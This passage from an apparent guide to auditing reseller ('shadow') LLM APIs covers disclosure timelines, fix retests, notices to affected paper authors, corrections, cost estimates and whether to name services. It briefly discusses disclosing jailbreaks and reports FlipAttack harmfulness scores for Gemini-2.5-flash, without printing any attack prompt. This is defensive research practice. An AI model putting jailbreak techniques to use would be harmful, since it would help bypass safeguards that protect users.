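- Day 30: She retests the endpoint.
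- Day 31: She publishes the measured differences, the dates of her messages and the steps that OpenAI is known to have completed.

OpenAI's silence does not delay the letter to service H on day 8, nor does it settle whether the publication should name the service.

An auditor reporting a jailbreak should never send the working prompt to an address she hasn't verified. The longer deadline for jailbreaks gives her more time between attempts to reach the provider. If the deadline passes without an answer, she should still publish only the general description, because the lack of a reply doesn't make the working prompt any safer to release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that frustrated researchers sometimes publish a flaw to force a quick repair.

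### Following up on an incomplete reply

A reply that stops short needs a more specific question than a general reminder.

| The company's reply | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|
| It has received the report | Asks who will repeat the test, and by what date |
| The service belongs to someone else | Asks for the result of the log search and for a contact at the responsible company |
| The problem is not serious | Asks which criterion the finding fails, and publishes both assessments |
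| It can't reproduce the result | Sends the unedited replies and the failure rate, and offers to run the test together |
| It has fixed the problem | Asks what changed and when, then retests |

None of these replies justifies an open-ended extension. The auditor can grant a short extension if the company names a step it will complete and a date, but a promise to "look into it" is not enough.

### Checking a fix

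A retest has to check for the flaw itself, not only repeat the old attack. *Don't Leak Your Keys* reports that some companies replaced an exposed key with a new one in the same place. The old key stopped working, but anyone could read the new one. Replaying only the old request, as Gao and colleagues did, would make this look like a repair. They would have had to capture new traffic from each app to see whether a new key was exposed.

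A company may block the exact wording of a jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness. The auditor should therefore test the fix with new wordings and different harmful requests. If none of 100 varied attempts succeeds, she can be about 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below 3%, provided the attempts are independent. A determined attacker might still find a wording that works and that she didn't try.

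For a substituted endpoint, she should buy access from a new account and repeat the identity tests and the benchmark that showed the problem. She should retest the official endpoint at the same time. Passing a single equality test is not enough, because that test misses many substitutes.

Cost is rarely a good reason to skip the retest. The prompt-caching tests that Gu and colleagues ran on chat models cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each, even in the version that used the most requests. An auditor can usually afford a second check about three months later, in case the company has reversed the change or the reseller has switched suppliers. She should add the dated result to the published finding, even if the endpoint passes.

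## Telling the researchers whose papers used the service

A model provider can close a reseller's accounts, but it can't correct papers that relied on the reseller. The researchers who wrote those papers often still have records showing which service produced which result, so they need to hear about the finding directly.

Zhang and colleagues have notified researchers whose papers are affected, and are still sending notices. They tell the researchers that the paper's public code appears to call a shadow API, describe the risks to reproducibility and provenance, and suggest checking provenance or rerunning the affected experiments on official endpoints. They present the notices as alerts about provenance, not as allegations of misconduct. Some recipients have acknowledged receipt. The group doesn't say how many notices it has sent, and it reports no reruns or corrections yet.

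Sending notices in batches is understandable, because someone has to read each repository first, which would take about 47 hours for 187 papers at 15 minutes each. But authors who hear last may spend months collecting more data through the service. An auditor can limit the harm by starting with the newest papers and with repositories that are still being updated, since their authors are most likely to be using the service now.

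### What the code and the tests can show

A reseller's address can be in a repository for reasons unrelated to the published results. The authors may have left it there as an example and used a private setting on their own computers. They may have copied it with another project's code, or used it for one small experiment. A student who maintains the code may have added it after the paper came out.

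Before contacting the authors, the auditor can partly check whether their results depended on the service. The repository's history usually shows when someone added the reseller's address, and the code shows which scripts use it. If the address first appeared after the paper's final version, the published results probably didn't depend on it. The auditor should still tell the authors, because anyone who downloads their code may send requests to the reseller without realising.

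Tests from late 2025 also don't show what an endpoint delivered to researchers who used it for an earlier paper. The GPT-5 version in the audit dates from 7 August 2025, so no paper accepted at a 2024 conference can have used it. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that all 17 services often changed their suppliers without clear notice. A service may therefore have delivered the genuine model two years earlier even if it failed in 2025, or a different model even if it passed.

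The group argued in that version that researchers can reasonably treat a service as unreliable if it has ever failed. A failure is a good reason to stop using the service, but it doesn't show that an earlier result is wrong.

The audit also tested only three of the 17 services closely, so the auditor has no measurements to report to an author whose code calls one of the other 14. At the three tested services, results varied by model. Gemini-2.5-pro passed fingerprinting at all three, and the auditor should also tell that to any author who used it.

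### A model notice

The following notice is for an author whose code calls one of the tested services:

> Subject: Possible use of a third-party API in the code for [paper]
>
> As of [date], the public code for your paper appears to call [address] in [file]. This address seems to belong to a reseller, not [model provider]. We don't know whether you used it for any published result. If you did, the model that answered may not be the one named in your paper, or it may have run with different settings. We tested this service between [dates]. [Result for the model in the paper, including any tests it passed, or "We did not test this model."] Our tests don't show what the service delivered when you ran your experiments. Please check which of your results came through this address. If an important result did, we suggest rerunning it on the official endpoint. We can share our test code. We are not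 alleging misconduct. We will not name you or your paper, and we will not pass your reply to [model provider]. We plan to publish our findings about the service on [date]. Until then, please discuss them only with your co-authors and anyone whose help you need to check your results. If we have misread your code, please tell us.

If the auditor hasn't tested a service, she should say so plainly instead of describing the tests, and add that some endpoints at three similar services behaved differently from the official ones.

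The promise about the model provider matters because an author who confirms that she used a reseller may be admitting that she broke the provider's terms. She could lose the official account she needs for a rerun. Before making this promise, the auditor should check with her institution that she can keep it.

The notice should go by private email to at least two authors, since the contact address on an old paper may no longer work. A public issue in the code repository would reach whoever maintains the code, but it would also identify the paper to everyone else.

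If nobody replies, one reminder after two weeks is reasonable. Finding the service's address in a paper's code doesn't justify a complaint to the journal. The case for writing to an editor is much stronger if the paper states that its results came through the service, the auditor tested the same model at about the same time, and the result could affect something like medical care. Even then, the authors should have a chance to answer first.

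### What an author should do with a notice

An author's first step is to save the records, because a reseller can close at any time and take its customers' usage history with it. Bills, configuration files, logs and unedited replies are all useful. The author can also ask the reseller for old usage records. Under the 30-day plan, the service receives its own letter on the same day as the authors, so asking wouldn't reveal the audit.

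She then records which endpoint produced each of the paper's results. Bills show which service received payment and when, and logs may contain the address of every request. The model name in a saved reply doesn't help, because the reseller controls that field.

If the prompts contained patient records or other confidential data, the author has a more urgent problem, because the reseller could read everything she sent. She should tell her institution's ethics board or data protection officer, whether or not the model was genuine.

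Next she decides whether a main claim relies on the results from the reseller. The answer depends largely on what the model did in the study.

| Role of the model | What a substitution could do |
|---|---|
| The model under study | Attach the wrong name to the result, so that the paper's claim describes another model |
| A baseline for the authors' own method | Make the new method look better or worse than it is |
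| A judge that scores other systems' answers | Shift every score, though a ranking may survive if the same judge scored all the systems |
| A source of training data | Make the description of the data wrong, even if the data are still useful |
| One part of a larger system | Leave a system that worked for the authors but that others can't reproduce |

Comparisons are safer to rely on than absolute scores. If a paper reports that one way of writing prompts beats another on the same endpoint, the result may be valid for whatever model answered, provided the endpoint delivered the same model throughout. If the service changed models between the two sets of runs, that change could account for the whole difference.

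### Rerunning the experiments

The author should rerun important results on the official endpoint, using the same dated version of the model if the provider still offers it. She can start with a random sample of questions. For a score near 70%, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is enough to detect a large drop like Gemini-2.5-flash's on medical questions. Detecting a difference of 3 or 4 points would need a much larger sample and several runs.

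If the rerun gives about the same score, the claim stands, whichever model produced the original answers. A different score doesn't prove substitution, because the official model or its default settings may have changed too. The author doesn't need to settle the cause before she corrects the paper. Readers need the official score and an explanation of how she obtained the old one.

If the provider has retired the model, rerunning the experiment on a newer version can show whether the conclusion holds today, but not whether the old number was right. If other researchers published the official model's replies to the same questions at the same settings, the author could use an equality test to compare them with her own saved replies. Without such a comparison, an honest correction would state that the results came through a third-party service and that nobody has verified which model produced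 them.

Authors without official access can ask a collaborator in a supported region to run the queries, and they should credit the collaborator. For some studies, an open model run on the authors' own computers would work as well, and they would know exactly which model they had used.

### Correcting the published paper

An author who finds that no published result used the reseller only has to remove the address from the code. Otherwise, the right correction depends on the rerun's outcome and where the paper appeared. The ACL Anthology hosts papers from ACL, one of the two conferences where the audit began its search. TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) is a journal that publishes its reviews. arXiv hosts preprints, which authors can post before peer review.

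| | arXiv | ACL Anthology | TMLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusions hold, but details or numbers change | Replacement | Erratum or revision | Change with the editors' approval |
| The main conclusion fails | Replacement that states this, or withdrawal | Retraction | Retraction |
| What stays public | Earlier versions, with their full text | The original PDF | The full revision history |

On arXiv, every replacement creates a new version, and the author gives the reason in the comments field. arXiv warns in *To replace an article* that readers who find no reason "will generally assume the worst". A suitable comment would be "Table 2 rerun on the official API, earlier results came through a third-party service, conclusions unchanged". Daily subscription emails leave out revisions after the fifth version, so subscribers could easily miss a correction to a paper with many versions.

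*Withdrawing an article*, also from arXiv, requires a public reason for withdrawing a paper and doesn't allow withdrawal as a way to update one. An author with new results should therefore post a replacement. Withdrawal makes more sense when nothing reliable is left to report, and even then anyone can open the earlier text.

The ACL Anthology distinguishes an erratum, a short note to read beside the original paper, from a revision, which replaces the paper. According to *Requesting Corrections* (2025), authors request either by filing an issue on GitHub. For a revision, they attach the new PDF and a brief, neutral summary of the changes. The staff aim to finish within four weeks but don't guarantee it. An erratum would be suitable for noting the access route and a revision for publishing new tables.

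The Anthology retracts papers for serious errors that can't be repaired and that drastically affect the findings. The process starts with a message to the Anthology's director, and each page of the retracted paper then carries a "RETRACTED" watermark. A paper whose main result holds up in a rerun is far from meeting the standard for retraction. Mentioning this in a notice to authors could help, because fear of retraction may keep some of them from replying.

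TMLR treats the published version of a paper as final and allows changes only in exceptional cases, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. To request a change, the author emails the Editors-in-Chief with the change and the reason for it. Under the *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, the Editors-in-Chief may ask the editor who handled the paper whether the change is correct, or whether a retraction or a separate publication would be better. Significant changes go in a section called "Post-Publication Changes", and the editors post a public comment. They can retract a paper for honest error as well as for misconduct.

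None of these routes reaches everyone who has already read or cited the paper. The Anthology can't regenerate its complete volumes or control how search engines handle a correction. The author can reach more readers by putting a notice at the top of the code repository, where people who reuse the work are likely to see it. She should also replace the reseller's address in the code.

All these corrections are public, so an author who corrects the record has to give up any confidentiality an auditor promised, at least for that paper.

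### What the reruns would cost

Zhang and colleagues base their estimate of the rerun costs on about 56 of the 187 papers (30%). They estimate $2,050 to $2,500 per paper, which covers 40 hours of work at $50 an hour plus API fees.

- Low estimate: 56 × $2,050 = $114,800
- High estimate: 56 × $2,500 = $140,000

The published range rounds the low estimate to $115,000. Labour makes up at least 80% of the cost. In an early measurement, the group sent 1,273 graduate-level science queries to GPT-5 for $14.84 at official prices. Cheaper access for academics might stop people from using resellers, but on these assumptions it would save at most $500 per paper that needs a rerun.

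The total depends mostly on the assumption that 30% of the papers need a rerun, for which there is no direct evidence. The first version of the paper called that share conservative because 45.83% of the 24 endpoints tested in late 2025 had failed fingerprinting. But that failure rate doesn't show how many papers need a rerun. The revised version more accurately calls the calculation "an illustrative scenario rather than an empirical estimate". If 10% of the papers needed a rerun, the cost would be roughly $40,000 to $50,000. If all of them did, it would be about $383,000 to $468,000.

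The true share could be above or below 30%. Many authors may find that nothing important in their papers came through the reseller. But authors usually can't find out what an old endpoint delivered, so careful ones would rerun any main result that came through a reseller, including many that were probably fine.

The estimate leaves out several other costs:

- Every author who receives a notice has to check her records, even if she then reruns nothing. At four hours each, 187 papers would add $37,400.
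- Some experiments cost far more than $500 to repeat. If a model's answers became training data, the authors may have to train their own model again, and a study with human raters may have to pay them again.
- Editors and reviewers have to handle the corrections.
- Other researchers may have built on the results. The 187 papers have more than 5,900 citations between them, and the group expressly excludes these later costs. Most citations probably don't depend on a specific number, so multiplying 5,900 by $2,000 would greatly exaggerate the harm.

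### How users learned of faults in other shared tools

The Willoughby–Hoye scripts, a set of Python scripts from 2014 that many chemists shared, help calculate the signals that a molecule should produce in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique for working out the structure of molecules. In *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D, Polar Oxazolines from the Cyanobacterium Leptolyngbya sp*, Neupane, Neupane and colleagues (2019) reported a fault in the scripts that made their results depend on the computer's operating system.

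For the same data, the scripts gave 173.2 on Windows 10 but 172.4 on one version of Linux, according to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*. The scripts relied on the operating system listing files in a fixed order. When it didn't, they could combine the energy of one molecular shape with the chemical shift of another, according to Chemistry World. The difference was small for this molecule but could be larger for others.

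The Hawaii team published the error, released corrected scripts and alerted the scripts' creators, who planned to correct their 2014 paper. One of them, Patrick Willoughby, publicly thanked the team. In *A Cautionary Tale*, Edmon (2019), at Harvard's research computing service, told anyone who had used the scripts to verify their results again with the patched version. The RRID registry of research tools still has a warning in its entry *Willoughby–Hoye Python Scripts A-D*, so a chemist who looks up the scripts years later can learn of the fault. The corrected scripts also alert the user to possible problems.

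Computing reported in a headline that hundreds of studies might be affected. There seems to be no public count of how many chemists checked their results. ChemistryViews notes that papers seldom state the operating system, so readers could rarely tell which ones had a problem, and the Hawaii team had to ask chemists in general to check their own work. An auditor of resellers has an advantage here because she can tell from a public address in the code whom to write to. But the chemists' results were easier to repair, because anyone who had kept the original files could run the corrected script on them, whereas a retired AI model may be impossible to run again.

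In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5.85 billion links to captioned images, contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, responded by publishing a notice about a safety review and taking the dataset offline. About eight months later, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version prepared with Stanford and two child protection organisations. The cleaning removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*.

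A new version of a dataset doesn't change the copies that people have already downloaded or the models they have trained. Stanford's report recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) cites a report that Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used generator, from the hosting platform Hugging Face. That is one visible response, though Runway may have had other reasons. Nobody appears to have counted how many other users replaced their copies.

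In both cases, the people responsible for the tool or dataset helped correct it and warn users. A reseller that substitutes models on purpose has good reason not to help, so authors may hear of the problem only from the auditor. The chemistry case suggests posting a permanent warning where people will look up the tool, as well as sending letters. For a reseller, the closest equivalent to that place is the repositories that contain its address.

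Neither case includes a response rate, so we can't tell from them how many authors will act on a notice. An auditor who writes to authors could measure this by recording how many received the notice, confirmed that a published result used the service, and reran it, as well as how many results changed and how many papers they corrected. She can publish these totals without identifying anyone, and could use them to replace the assumed 30% with a measured figure, at least for the authors who replied.

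### What to record before a problem appears

In the first version of their audit, Zhang and colleagues advised researchers not to use shadow APIs at all. In the revised version, they still recommend official access wherever it is available, but accept that a ban is impractical for people who can't get it. They advise those researchers to treat a reseller's endpoint as an untrusted instrument and to test it before and during the study.

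Their checklist covers much of what belongs in an auditor's evidence file: the endpoint's address, model version, date and price, the unedited replies, and the test results and accuracy of at least three runs. The group also wants researchers to:

- Run the identity tests before the study begins. If an endpoint fails any of them, the authors shouldn't present its results as typical of the named model.
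- Run short repeat tests, daily or every few thousand requests, because a reseller can change models in the middle of a study. A fixed subset of the LLMmap questions is enough.
- Save the probabilities of the words in each reply, if the service provides them.
- Report the access details in a footnote or in the description of the experiment, and release the saved replies with the paper.

An author who has time for only part of this should keep the address, the model version, the date and the unedited replies. Saving them takes almost no effort during the study, and a researcher usually can't recreate the replies once the endpoint has changed. If the replies contain personal data, she can store them privately and publish only a hash.

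The same records are worth keeping for official endpoints, because a provider can also change or retire a model. The saved replies may then be the best remaining evidence of how it behaved. A researcher who had used the same model through a reseller could also compare her results with those replies.

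## Naming or anonymising the service and the papers

After writing to the model provider, the service and the researchers who used it, the auditor still has to decide whose names to publish. Zhang and colleagues named the developers of the models they tested but not the researchers who wrote the 187 papers. They also withheld the resellers' names, but changed how they disguised them between one version of their paper and the next.

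### How much to reveal

| What the auditor publishes | Who can act on it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate figures | Conference chairs, model providers, researchers deciding whether to use resellers at all | Nobody directly, though others can run a similar study |
| Coded letters | The same people, who can now see how much services differ | Readers, but only for contradictions among the published results |
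| Partly masked names | Also customers who recognise their own supplier | Those customers |
| Gated access | Approved researchers, and companies or regulators if the terms allow it | The approved people |
| Delayed naming | Everyone, after the delay | Anyone who can still buy access or has kept old records |
| Full naming | Everyone at once | Anyone who buys access before the service changes |

The auditor can combine these options. For example, she could use letters instead of names in the paper, give approved researchers the evidence file, and publish the names three months later.

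Overall, 11 of the 24 endpoints in the audit failed fingerprinting. That total may be enough for a conference chair considering a rule about resellers, but a customer learns little from it about her own supplier. The results by letter show that five of eight endpoints failed at service A, four at service H and only two at service E. Letters also let readers compare different results for the same service and find mistakes that an average would hide.

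Partly masked names mostly help people who already know the service. Anyone else has to guess, and a wrong guess could harm a business that the auditor never tested. Two of the 17 services in the audit's list share the same first and last letters, so a reader could easily take one for the other.

Gated access lets other researchers check an accusation before the public hears it. But the auditor usually decides who gets access, and she could turn away the people most likely to find her mistakes. It would be better for her to publish the conditions in advance and let someone else apply them, such as her university's research ethics office. Approved readers can use the hash she deposited earlier to confirm that nobody has altered the evidence file.

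Delayed naming gives the service time to respond, but the name may come too late for customers, since four of the 17 resellers closed before Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. Naming a closed service would still help researchers who had used it for older work. A closed service is also easier to name than an open one because the publicity can't bring it new customers.

### What changed between the two versions

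In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had applied "strict anonymization" to the resellers. They wanted to avoid advertising illicit services and to limit the legal risk to individual operators. In the revised version, they print partly masked names and domains, promise gated access to the full evidence, and replace exact counts of citations and GitHub stars with round numbers. Both versions report the papers only in aggregate.

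The change was more gradual than this suggests. A version that still claimed strict anonymisation already had an appendix of names and domains, which the group had partly redacted to avoid sending the services more traffic. A name with visible letters isn't strictly anonymous. An auditor can avoid the problem by describing what she has hidden, for instance "We show only the first and last letters".

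Rounded counts make a service harder to recognise, but they can't undo the earlier disclosure, because arXiv keeps old versions of a paper in full. Masked names make a service easier to recognise, and the code letters have stayed the same, so a reader who recognises service H from its masked name can go back to the earlier version and connect the claims there to a company. An auditor can reveal more later but can't take anything back, so she has to decide how much to reveal before the first version goes online.

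### How exact figures identify a service

An exact total of GitHub stars or citations can identify a service that a paper leaves unnamed, because the counts for each project and paper are public. Suppose a paper reports that the projects using an unnamed service have 41,387 stars between them (an invented figure). An outsider could list the resellers she knows, search public code for each one's address, add up the stars of the projects she finds for each, and look for the matching total. The totals change daily, but she could use archived copies from the date of the count if the paper gives it, as the audit does.

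A rounded figure like "more than 40,000" fits more services than an exact one. But rounding protects an average service better than the most popular one, which readers may be able to identify from its rank alone.

Details that seem harmless one at a time can also identify a service in combination. If there are N candidates, and the published details fit fractions f₁, f₂ and f₃ of them, the expected number that fit all three is

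N × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

provided the details are unrelated. With 1,000 resellers and three details that each fit one in ten, only about one reseller is left. Payment methods, registration and prices are all details of this kind. The revised paper still gives prices to the cent for eight models at each tested service. Prices rounded to the nearest 10% of the official rate would have supported most of the same conclusions.

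Before publishing, the auditor can ask a colleague who doesn't know which services were audited to spend a day trying to identify them from the draft. If the colleague succeeds, the auditor should either remove detail or treat the draft as naming them.

### A finding that changed after publication

In the first version, Zhang and colleagues wrote that service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-5 "while delivering a downgraded backend", but in the same version they had identified that endpoint as GPT-5 by fingerprinting.

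The other evidence was mixed. The endpoint passed the equality test on mathematics questions (p = 0.61) but failed it on science questions (p < 0.01). At official prices, its output for the same questions was worth only 52% as much as OpenAI's. The model may have reasoned less, or the service may have cut its answers short. A customer who paid extra could fairly complain about either, but neither shows that a cheaper model had answered.

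The fingerprint threshold also changed. The first version recommended flagging an endpoint whose distance exceeded 1.2 times the official distance, which for GPT-5 is 13.14 × 1.2 = 15.77. The revised version raised the limit to 1.25 times, or 16.43. Service H's endpoint, at 16.24, fails the first version's check but passes the revised one on the same measurement.

If the first version had named service H, customers and competitors would have read an accusation that the paper's own results didn't support, and many would never have seen the revision. The code letter prevented most of that damage, and the results by endpoint let readers find the contradiction. The episode is a good reason to let outsiders check results before naming a service. The contradiction doesn't weaken every finding about service H, since the evidence on GPT-4o-mini is much stronger.

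### The case for naming

Customers can't leave a bad service if they don't know which one it is, and price is a poor guide. In the first version of the audit, a regression across the 24 endpoints showed no clear relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy (p = 0.49). Three services are too few to rule out a relationship, and most of the relays that failed Wu and colleagues' tests were among the cheapest, though some cost more.

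If the auditor names three services, customers who leave them but can't get official access may move to one of the 14 that she didn't test closely, and that service could be worse. She should therefore state that a service's absence from the list is not evidence in its favour.

It also makes more sense to name endpoints than whole services. At service E, GPT-5-mini passed fingerprinting and all four of its equality tests, while GPT-5 failed fingerprinting and both of its equality tests. Neither a warning about service E as a whole nor a statement that it had passed would be accurate for both endpoints.

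Naming the service also lets outsiders with their own accounts repeat the test and collect new evidence. Gated access only partly replaces this, because approved readers mostly re-examine the evidence the auditor collected. If an outsider gets a different result, though, the service may have changed since the auditor's test.

### Whether naming puts pressure on companies

Audits of facial analysis software provide some evidence that naming works. The Gender Shades audit tested how well commercial systems guessed people's gender from photographs, and published the results for IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which makes Face++. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' systems on the same benchmark in August 2018, and also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

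All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest improvement was for darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Amazon and Kairos did much worse than the named companies:

| Company outside the first audit | Overall error | Error for darker-skinned women |
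|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

The gap between the two groups isn't enough to show that naming had an effect, because Raji and Buolamwini report only one round of tests for Amazon and Kairos, which may also have improved since the first audit. At least one named company must have started with an error rate of 30.4% or more for darker-skinned women, since its rate fell by that much. Amazon's 31.37% could therefore be a typical starting point, or the result of progress from a higher rate.

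The named companies may also have improved for other reasons. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New study reveals racial bias in facial recognition software* quotes IBM's and Microsoft's responses when the first audit came out. IBM said it had been steadily improving its software and would release a better service that same month, and Microsoft said it had already taken steps. A company can't rebuild a product in a few days, so at least some of the work probably began before publication. But IBM gave its statement to Buolamwini, so it evidently knew about her results, and the prospect of publicity could have hurried the release.

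Even if the audit caused the improvement, naming the companies was only one part of the audit. The companies also learned what was wrong and which benchmark would expose it, which they could have learned from a private report. A company that knows the benchmark may also improve its score by more than it improves the product. To isolate the effect of naming, researchers would have to report privately to many companies and then publicly name a random half of them.

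I still find it hard to dismiss improvements this large at all three companies. But these were established businesses that controlled their own products and had reputations to protect. An anonymous reseller can respond to bad publicity by reopening under a new name and domain.

### The case for anonymity

The auditor may be wrong, especially if she relies on a single failed fingerprint test. Careful wording helps by limiting what she claims, but customers who read that an endpoint "resembled Qwen2.5-7B" will probably still conclude that the service cheats. She can reduce errors by inviting the service to comment and asking an outsider to check the analysis.

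Zhang and colleagues also worried that naming a service would advertise it. This is most likely with services that do well, such as Service E, which was cheaper than OpenAI and Google and came close to the official APIs in mathematics and science. Many readers would take its name as a recommendation. The auditor could name only the endpoints that failed, but that would give a one-sided picture of the service. People who want a reseller can find one without her help, so I'd give the risk of advertising less weight than the risk of a false accusation.

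A business that loses customers may sue for defamation, broadly a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The law varies by country, but in England a defendant who relies on the truth of a statement has to prove it. "GPT-4o-mini at service H scored far lower in mathematics than OpenAI's endpoint" is much easier to prove than "service H deceives its customers", because the evidence file contains the scores but nothing about what the operator knew. Masked names and code letters offer only partial protection, because a business may still be able to sue if some readers could identify it.

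A reseller might hesitate to sue if the case would require it to reveal its suppliers. The auditor shouldn't count on that, because defending against even a weak claim can take a lot of time and money. Her institution's lawyers should read the exact sentence that names the service, together with the evidence for it.

Naming can also harm individuals. At 15 of the 17 services, payments went to a person instead of a company, so naming the service could come close to naming its operator. A university laboratory runs another service on the list, which the group did not test closely. Naming it could bring suspicion on staff and students over a fault nobody has shown to exist.

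Some customers may be relying on bad medical answers from a service. Protecting them can justify publishing the service's address, but they don't need the operator's name or payment account to avoid the service. The auditor should leave out those details even when she names the service.

### Why authors should get more protection

A reseller earns money from customers who trust its labels, including authors who relied on it for their papers. It can find out what it delivers more easily than those customers can.

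Readers of a paper need to know if a result is unreliable, but the author, who has the records, can usually tell them more accurately than the auditor can. A public list of 187 papers would cast doubt on all of them, including any that never used a reseller for a published result.

The auditor can't fully protect authors once she names the service. Anyone who knows its address can search public code for it and find many of the same repositories, as Zhang and colleagues did. An auditor who has promised not to name a paper should consider this before she publishes the address.

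Under the 30-day plan, the auditor notifies authors on day 8, 23 days before publication. That gives them enough time to look through bills and logs, but perhaps not to find a collaborator with official access and rerun the experiments. The auditor could publish the finding under a code letter on day 31 and name the service on day 90, which would give authors 82 days before the service is named. The notice to authors should then give both dates and explain that the service's name may lead readers to their code.

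Aggregate figures can also expose authors. If a table shows one affected paper from a particular university, colleagues may guess whose it is. The auditor can merge small groups until each contains at least ten papers, or leave out the breakdown.

Once an author publishes a correction that mentions the reseller, the auditor can ask to cite the correction as an example for others.

### Deciding whether to name a service

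The auditor can start by writing the exact sentence that would name the service, and then ask:

1. Would the sentence still be true if the cause turned out to be innocent?
2. Has the service had a chance to answer, and has an outsider checked the analysis?
3. Who could act on the name but can't act without it?
4. Who else would the name expose?
5. Could a less open option help the same people?

The writer needs to rewrite any sentence that depends on the operator's guilt before going any further. She should normally wait until the service has had a chance to answer.

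Service A is an anonymous reseller that has no verified registration and whose payments go to an individual. The evidence on its GPT-5 endpoint conflicts, so an accusation of substitution fails the first question. The poor medical answers from Gemini-2.5-flash are a better reason to name the service, because the measured drop holds whatever its cause. But naming it would add little, because all three tested resellers had the same problem. A public warning not to use Gemini-2.5-flash through a reseller for medical questions without testing it first would help more people and wouldn't expose any of the authors.

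Code letters and gated access are enough for service A. That would change if the service put its customers in immediate danger and ignored a request to stop, because customers would then need the name to protect themselves. Waiting until day 90 would be hard to justify in that case.

I would name service H for its GPT-4o-mini endpoint on day 90, if it had been given a chance to comment and a retest had produced the same result. Service H is also a reseller, but it is a registered company that can respond to the claim. The sentence about the measured differences would be true whatever caused them, and the problem is specific enough that customers would benefit from knowing the name. I wouldn't make the same accusation about its GPT-5 endpoint.

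A registered cloud host that sells an open model is the easiest of the third parties to name. Gao and colleagues did so in their Llama study, and reported only measured differences. Anyone can download the weights and repeat such a test, the company can correct its settings, and customers can move to another host. Naming the host poses little risk to researchers who used it, because buying from an established host doesn't usually mean evading a regional restriction. The auditor can therefore name the host when she first publishes. She should include the endpoints that passed, which in the Llama study were 20 of 31.

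A finding about a frontier developer's own model is hardly useful if the report doesn't name the developer and the model. On a second set of harmful requests in the shadow API audit, Gemini-2.5-flash had a harmfulness score of 0.95 under FlipAttack through Google's API and about 0.82 through the resellers. A report that "a well-known model" scored 0.95 would not help a business decide whether to use Gemini, and other researchers couldn't repeat the test. Once any embargo ends, the auditor should name the developer, the model and its version, but continue to withhold a working prompt.

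An auditor who depends on a frontier developer for access or funding may still be tempted to leave out the company's name. Doing so for that reason serves her own interests and doesn't protect users or authors. If she does, she should state the reason in the paper.
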